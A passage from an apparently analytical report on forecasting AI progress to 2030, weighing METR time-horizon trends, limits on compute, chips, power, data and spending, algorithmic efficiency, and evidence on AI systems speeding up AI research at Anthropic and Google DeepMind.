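| 131 days | 4,900 hours | 31 hours |
| 89 days | 400,000 hours | 73 hours |

The largest numbers are far beyond the measure's range, so they don't work as predictions. METR rounds a doubling time of 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half, and that rounding alone accounts for the gap between 135 and 223 hours. The choice of test tasks matters even more. For the period since 2023, METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same AI systems. By mid-2030, the 165-day doubling time leads to 720 hours and the 131-day one to 4,900.

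The slowing rule removes most of this disagreement. Its curve grows roughly as a power of time, much more slowly than an exponential, so a faster start produces only a limited lead. Even starting from an 89-day doubling time, it reaches only 73 hours, about half of what constant growth reaches with a seven-month doubling time. For a planner choosing between the OECD's two middle scenarios, whether growth will slow therefore matters more than how fast it is now.

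Of all the inputs, r has the least evidence to support it, and Annex D gives no derivation for the 30%. If "Progress Slows" lengthened each doubling by only 10%, to mirror the accelerating scenario, its horizon in mid-2030 would be 35 hours. METR compared several curves for systems released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in finite time. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

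These fits support r = 1 for the past. The shorter doubling times in recent years could mean r is below 1, but a single jump to a faster pace around 2024 would look much the same. Later measurements can help distinguish the two, but they can't rule out a slowdown that hasn't begun. To choose r, a forecaster needs an argument about causes, such as limits on computing power or AI systems taking over part of AI research.

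Published uncertainty bands usually leave out the possibility that the trend itself will change. Wijk and colleagues altered their data at random 10,000 times and recalculated when the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They kept growth exponential throughout, and warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from the gap between test tasks and real work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), on the economics of AI coding tools, extends trend lines from 2019 and 2023 to a working year of 2,000 hours. Its bands account for which AI systems are in the sample, but not for the choice of tasks. A narrow band on such a chart means the past trend is well measured. As Sarma and colleagues note, extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

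### Where the measure breaks down

The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours, so the 135 hours in "Progress Continues" is more than four times longer than anything METR has tested. The set also has few long tasks. In the 2026 update, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. Fithian sees no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length in the same way beyond 30 hours. If it rises more slowly, the horizon could increase sharply without much improvement in AI, and if it rises faster, the horizon could stall while AI keeps improving.

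Very long tasks are also a doubtful concept. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Most person-year projects can be at least partly divided among several people, and it is unclear how many indivisible tasks of that length exist. Wijk and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. An AI system that can learn a job in a month might not need a fundamentally new ability to work on it for a year. That would make the OECD's cap sensible, although exactly where to set it is a matter of judgment.

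A horizon for software tasks also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues applied their rules to seven kinds of task, using data from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The table shows four of these, using 50% horizons and the OECD's 24-hour days.

| | Competition mathematics | Software | Computer use | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 119 minutes | 137 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 93 minutes |
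| Doubling time | 2.9 months | 7 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Progress Stalls, mid-2030 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Progress Slows, mid-2030 | 17 days | 2 days | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Progress Continues, mid-2030 | Over a month | 24 days | Over a month | 1 day |
| Progress Accelerates, mid-2030 | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month | 1 day |

The scenarios hardly differ for driving. At 20 months per doubling, fewer than four doublings fit into the period, so it matters little whether they speed up or slow down. A transport ministry could use almost the same assumption about self-driving cars in both of the OECD's faster scenarios, but a ministry concerned with office work would need a different assumption for each.

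Computer use seems to overtake software by 2030, although its starting horizon is about 75 times shorter. This is partly an artefact of the doubling times used. Hobbs and colleagues gave software its long-run doubling time of seven months, but METR, in its comparison, put it at about four months since 2024, the same as for computer use. With a four-month doubling time, software would pass the OECD's cap in 2028 even under the constant rule.

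The data behind the other columns are also weaker. METR reused public test scores for the comparison instead of running new experiments. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as in its software tests. For driving, it used a different method, based on how long a Tesla drives before a person has to intervene. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which counts somewhat against the slowing rule. But it suspected that people design and publish tests mainly in fields where progress is about to happen.

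A time horizon is the wrong measure for some work. Across 3,000 questions about videos, METR found almost no relationship between the length of the relevant footage and how hard the question was for AI. In a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete it. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that the best AI systems at the time completed little more than 40% of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, yet could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR also notes that its tests hardly cover the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

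Even within software, a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. Wijk and colleagues gave a few real problems from METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, the 135 hours in "Progress Continues" would correspond to between 8 and 27 hours for someone who already knew the code. An employer planning for 2030 would then plan for AI that can do one to three and a half days of an experienced engineer's work, instead of 17.

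## Assumptions about computing power and algorithms

In the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario, the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate until 2030. This requires developers to keep multiplying their training compute and researchers to keep finding methods that get more out of it. If one of these slows and the other doesn't make up for it, the outcome will be closer to the "Progress Slows" scenario.

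Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes a detailed case that the growth will last. Its baseline method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast an input has grown, looking for the causes, and assuming the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Training compute had grown four to five times a year since 2010. On that trend, the largest training runs of 2030 would take about 10^29 operations, a thousand times as many as in 2025. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years for a run that size. Bengio and colleagues assume fivefold annual growth and arrive at 3,000 times the current compute, which shows how much small differences in the rate matter. Epoch also found that the cost of training a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year and its power demand 2.1-fold. By 2030, the cluster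 for the largest run would cost around $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts, more than almost any power station produces.

Epoch AI had several reasons to expect this. The trend had held for more than 14 years, and extrapolating it in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. Companies had already planned and priced clusters for 2028. Leading developers' revenues were roughly tripling each year, which would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. More compute was also still improving results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on a test of difficult science questions, where a tenfold increase in compute had recently added about 14%. Epoch thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a loss of confidence among investors, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power, and the most likely cause of an acceleration was AI systems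 taking over much of AI research.

### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | What a developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
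| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Training steps that must follow one another, each with a minimum duration | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible, and that power would run short first, then chips. Its estimates span very wide ranges, more than 3,000-fold for data, so the study is better evidence that no physical limit clearly rules out the trend than that the trend will continue.

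The power estimate depends heavily on how long a training run lasts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, needed 16,000 chips and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. By 2025, Epoch thought training runs might have settled at about two months, because rivals who start later with better chips and methods can overtake a developer whose run takes too long. Without the longer runs, the estimate rises to 17 gigawatts.

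Data centre construction is still fast enough to support a training run of 10^29 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million H100s could support a run of 9 × 10^29 operations, so 10^29 would take about 11 million. If Hyperion opens on time and the record then doubles only once a year, a single site will be large enough for such a run in 2029.

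Chip supply is a tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while because each uses only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, about 2.5% in 2025. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, as Epoch projected in 2025, the largest run will use about 70% of that capacity after five years. If capacity triples each year, as Epoch later estimated it did in 2025, the share will be about 19%.

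Individual developers face a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, chip production would limit their compute to growing about as fast as the world's.

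They could then keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry spent far more. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so quadrupling purchases of computing power every year means multiplying spending by 2.7 every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual investment would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

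Money is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Training costs are now rising 3.5-fold a year, faster than the rate given in the 2025 report. Yet the leading developers haven't pulled back. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even if budgets stopped growing, each year's purchases would still add about 50% more computing power than the previous year's, as long as chips kept improving at the current rate.

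Data is the hardest of these limits to assess. Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of human-written text contains 10^14 to 10^15 tokens, and that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. It expected images, video and AI-generated text to fill the gap. DeepSeek, for example, seems to have turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of generated tokens when it trained its R1 model to reason. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that this kind of training may mostly bring out abilities a model has already acquired from human text. It also predicts that the text will run out at about the time compute growth falls to a third or a quarter of its current rate, between 2027 and 2029. By its estimate, repeating the scaling of the six years or so after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years.

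It is hard to tell whether growth in training compute has already begun to slow. Epoch still puts it at fivefold a year since 2020, but has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. More current figures for chips, buildings and spending suggest that the trend could plausibly continue until about 2028 but would be increasingly difficult to sustain after that.

### How a compute slowdown would affect the time horizon

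Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate what slower growth in compute would do to AI capabilities. It has two equations. The first makes the 50% time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the algorithmic gain:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve. Researchers try out ideas with experimental compute, E, and the pace also depends on what they have already discovered:

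dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, so algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.

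Whitfill and colleagues then add two observations: from 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, that makes F a power law, with some exponent γ. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the result is:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are measured on a log scale, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth.

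To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained with the same methods, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most of the time horizons from other test scores. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The slopes were similar in both families, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so a developer needs 4.6 times the effective compute to double the horizon.

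The same slope gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. If the horizon doubles every seven months, effective compute must be growing about 14-fold a year. Training compute grows roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better algorithms. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about twofold to 37-fold.

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening in the test might suggest, the delays get longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years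 late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

The main version of the model assumes that only compute limits research, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, cannot speed it up. This rules out a runaway acceleration driven by AI systems improving software on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins.

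Later measurements fit the model less well. METR's doubling time for 2023 onwards has fallen to 131 days, although Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no matching jump. Epoch also finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. New methods can evidently change the pace of progress for a time without a comparable change in training compute. The predicted slowdown remains untested because the projection behind it has compute growing at almost its usual rate until 2028.

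### Whether better algorithms need more compute

A compute slowdown matters less if algorithms keep improving despite it. They might not, either because researchers need compute to discover better methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, or because those methods improve results only in large training runs.

The best evidence that discovering new algorithms does not depend on large amounts of compute comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But counting innovations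 gives a minor refinement the same weight as a major one, and among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. OpenAI's spending also suggests that experiments need a lot of compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

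The evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute is stronger for using a method than for finding one. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

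The transformer's advantage grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues raised the performance they required, its lead over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, widened from about 8-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated that lead to 352-fold at about 10^22 operations, which was on trend for notable models in 2023 but far below the largest runs. A better division of compute between model size and training data, whose benefit also depends on scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, 88% of which, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the two changes that depend on scale. If that is right, much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress happened because developers kept training larger models, and that progress could slow substantially if they stopped.

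This result rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. The study also ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason. But it shows that the usual estimates of efficiency gains depend on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers with one later improvement appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

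Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) partly support Gundlach and colleagues. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they analysed 809 language models and attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They warn that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. Their figure probably overstates the role of compute, because the compute behind the top model rose almost 5,000-fold between the first and last periods in their data, far more than the usual trend would give in about two years. The top model in their first period was Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. Over the same period, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year, which matches the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. Smaller models gained especially from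 better methods.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains were biased towards large scale, and illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and improving A to 1,000 changes nothing until developers train with more compute. If capability worked this way, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. But the bias may instead exist because researchers expected training runs to keep getting larger and developed methods suited to large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed size, and the historical record can't show how many they would find.

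A more direct test would measure how much new methods improve capability at several fixed compute budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes this but leaves it to future work. Equal gains at every budget would mean that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on scale. Some dependence seems likely, but the evidence so far doesn't establish the strict proportionality in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

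### Slow, middle and fast paths

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, and 2.5-fold for pre-training frontier models if gains depend on scale. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2- to 6-fold. The table combines fairly modest differences in compute and algorithms into three paths and converts effective compute into a time horizon using the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured.

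| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute per year | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| Algorithmic gain per year | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 6-fold |
| Growth in effective compute per year | 6-fold | 14-fold | 30-fold |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 10 months | 7 months | 5.4 months |
| Growth in the horizon over four years | 28-fold | 120-fold | 480-fold |

The middle column reproduces the seven-month doubling time because Whitfill and colleagues calculated the 3.5-fold gain from that trend. Other forecasters choose different middle values. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get tenfold growth in effective compute a year, which it calls conservative. That rate falls between the slow and middle columns.

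Recent progress has been faster than even the fast column shows. At the same slope, a doubling time of 131 days requires effective compute to grow about 70-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, algorithms have to improve 14-fold, more than the highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues list. Either algorithmic progress has sped up considerably, or doubling the horizon now takes a smaller increase in effective compute than it did for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

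The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the dispute over algorithms matters. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms still improve 3.5-fold a year, the horizon grows about 51-fold in four years. If their improvement slows in proportion, to 2.3-fold, the horizon grows 24-fold, about one doubling less. A planner can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the link between compute and algorithmic progress if the slowdown is mild. The difference is much larger if compute stops growing altogether. Independent algorithmic progress would still lengthen the horizon about tenfold in four years, but if algorithmic progress were strictly proportional to compute growth, the horizon would eventually stop growing.

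## The assumption about AI doing AI research

All three paths above (slow, middle and fast) take the rate of algorithmic progress as given. That works while people do the research, because the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments change fairly gradually. But AI systems now do part of this research. If each generation makes the next arrive sooner, algorithmic progress accelerates and no longer follows a steady trend.

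Rapid scenarios, such as the acceleration that Bengio and colleagues describe, usually depend on this research feedback. A moderate scenario can include AI that does research, but it assumes that the speed-up stays small or runs into limits before it can sustain itself.

### How the feedback works

Developers give their AI systems research work, such as writing code and running experiments, so the same staff can test more ideas each month. Some of those ideas lead to better algorithms, which make the next AI system more capable, so it can take on more of the work. The better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so the same chips can run more copies of the system.

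Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard equation for research, close to the one that Whitfill and colleagues used:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling research output less than doubles the speed of progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. As before, β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

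When only people do research, R grows as fast as developers hire. The feedback begins when R depends on A. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling A doubles the research those chips can do. R is then proportional to A, and dividing the equation by A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the return on research. Growth speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, because each round of progress then adds less research effort than the next round needs to happen as quickly. The table uses invented values and assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

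| | Feedback fades | Feedback holds steady | Feedback runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| β | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Return on research, λ/β | 0.6 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 32% longer | Same length | 10% shorter |
| Time for five doublings | 9.4 years | 5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 47 years | 10 years | 6.5 years |

These changes in doubling time are close to the ones Hobbs and colleagues chose for their slowing and accelerating scenarios, although their rules apply to the time horizon. The runaway column goes to infinity after about ten years, but for the first five doublings it is less than a year ahead of the steady column, so early data would hardly distinguish them.

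A large speed-up also doesn't show that runaway feedback has begun. Suppose AI multiplies research output tenfold once and then stops improving it. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes four times as fast. But researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace gradually falls back to what growth in staff and compute can support, though the developer keeps its lead. Progress stays at the higher pace only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

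### Tasks and experiments that hold it back

The simple case assumes that AI can do everything. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and treats them as complements: writing code faster helps less if a person still has to decide what to build. With u as the share of tasks that only people can do, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above this ceiling:

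maximum output = output of people alone / u^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. At σ = 0, extra work can't compensate at all; Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61. If people still have to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output at most sixfold if σ is 0.61 and twofold if it is 0. If they have to do a tenth, the limits are about 370-fold and tenfold. A scenario in which "AI does 90% of AI research" is therefore compatible with a very wide range of speed-ups.

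AI systems also have to do more useful work per chip. If they only learn to do more tasks, the developer spreads the same chips over more work and gains no additional AI labour. A runaway with a fixed number of chips therefore requires returns above 1 on both capability (how fast the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks) and efficiency (how fast each chip's useful output grows).

Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, using METR's time horizons. In that calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The estimate is probably generous, because it assumes that research consists of tasks whose lengths are distributed like those in METR's test set, and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. Much research is less clearly specified than METR's tasks.

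Tadepalli calculates an efficiency return of only 1.07 by dividing the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of research staff's yearly growth (about 2.4-fold). The efficiency estimate pools four sources, and the equation gives a different kind of future depending on the choice among them.

| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
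| Prices for running models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute for training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute for training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed most past gains to methods that help only in large training runs. If their result also holds for the cost of running AI, the feedback weakens quickly. The prices are the most direct evidence, but they cover only a few open models over a short period.

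Tadepalli also drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws produced a runaway. The input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, not to express a degree of belief, so the 49% isn't a probability. The draws are more useful for showing what a moderate path requires. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a runaway, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. At the baseline growth in staff, the feedback fades if the efficiency of running AI improves less than about 2.4-fold a year, whatever happens to capability.

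The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most important limit. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and experiments, so that it grows with the square root of each. If AI multiplies labour a hundredfold while experimental compute stays fixed, output rises tenfold. In the simple equation, the square root halves the return on research, so the 1.33 in the runaway column becomes 0.67 and the feedback fades.

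### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. The group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes experimental compute and emphasises "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

The model uses METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when a developer could replace its entire coding staff with AI. Faster coding then speeds up research, but by less and less as compute for experiments runs short. Meanwhile, the AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, at which point the developer no longer needs human researchers. Progress may then reach superintelligence within months, or stall until the developer gets more compute.

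Whether progress can then accelerate through better taste alone depends on three estimates: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the median values of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't cause a runaway. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Low values for the first two estimates and a high value for the third give the more moderate paths. Growth in compute can still make progress fast in those cases, since the model doesn't hold the stock of chips fixed.

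The forecast also depends on how time horizons grow. By default, they grow faster than exponentially. When Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, switched to exponential growth and left the other settings alone, the forecast date for the automation of coding became five years later, 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, in line with the recent trend, the date was 2030.

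The group's earlier model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This ignores how ideas get harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimated boost from early AI systems moved the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder back by about two years. Adding experimental compute to the model moved it back another year. Together with other changes to the inputs, these revisions moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new data did.

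### Acceleration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best outside evidence on research feedback comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

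The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

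METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Developers can speed up without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had already accelerated to two to three times their earlier pace when reasoning models appeared. By then, developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer.

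Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the doubling than for its cause. Even the evidence for the doubling comes partly from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

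If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. On the middle path in the preceding section, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and effective compute grows 14-fold. Doubling that pace means 196-fold growth a year. If compute still grows fourfold, algorithms have to improve 49-fold, about three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons similarly and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. A two- to threefold gain in algorithms then requires labour to speed up by the square of that gain, or four- to ninefold. Because easier ideas also run out sooner, Cotra very roughly estimates a tenfold speedup in labour. In Cotra's reading, this would also put Anthropic past the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its own safety policy.

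Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower figure of about fivefold and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eightfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If any of these figures is about right, bottlenecks already absorb most of the gain in labour.

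In October, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

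All of this can be true. Anthropic may have automated more of its research than Google DeepMind has, and the two companies' indexes measure progress differently. Writing most of the code also isn't the same as doing most of the research. If people have to steer nearly nine in ten changes, they can still limit how fast the work goes.

Kavukcuoglu's remark is also compatible with a steady index. Because ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires research effort to keep growing. AI could supply much of that growth and prevent a slowdown without making progress faster. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, since each new model may improve on the last by less. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models than the October report covered. But an interview remark isn't a measurement, so it is weak evidence that Google DeepMind's pace has changed.

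### The survey on a threefold acceleration

Before any of these measurements, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey, published in August 2025, that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with very good records on general forecasting questions) how likely a much larger, threefold acceleration was. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

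The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a much faster build-up of physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely source of acceleration.

Both groups also forecast what would follow if AI passed various tests. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median forecast was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Success on day-long research tasks would have barely changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The groups disagreed again when asked to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely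 than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

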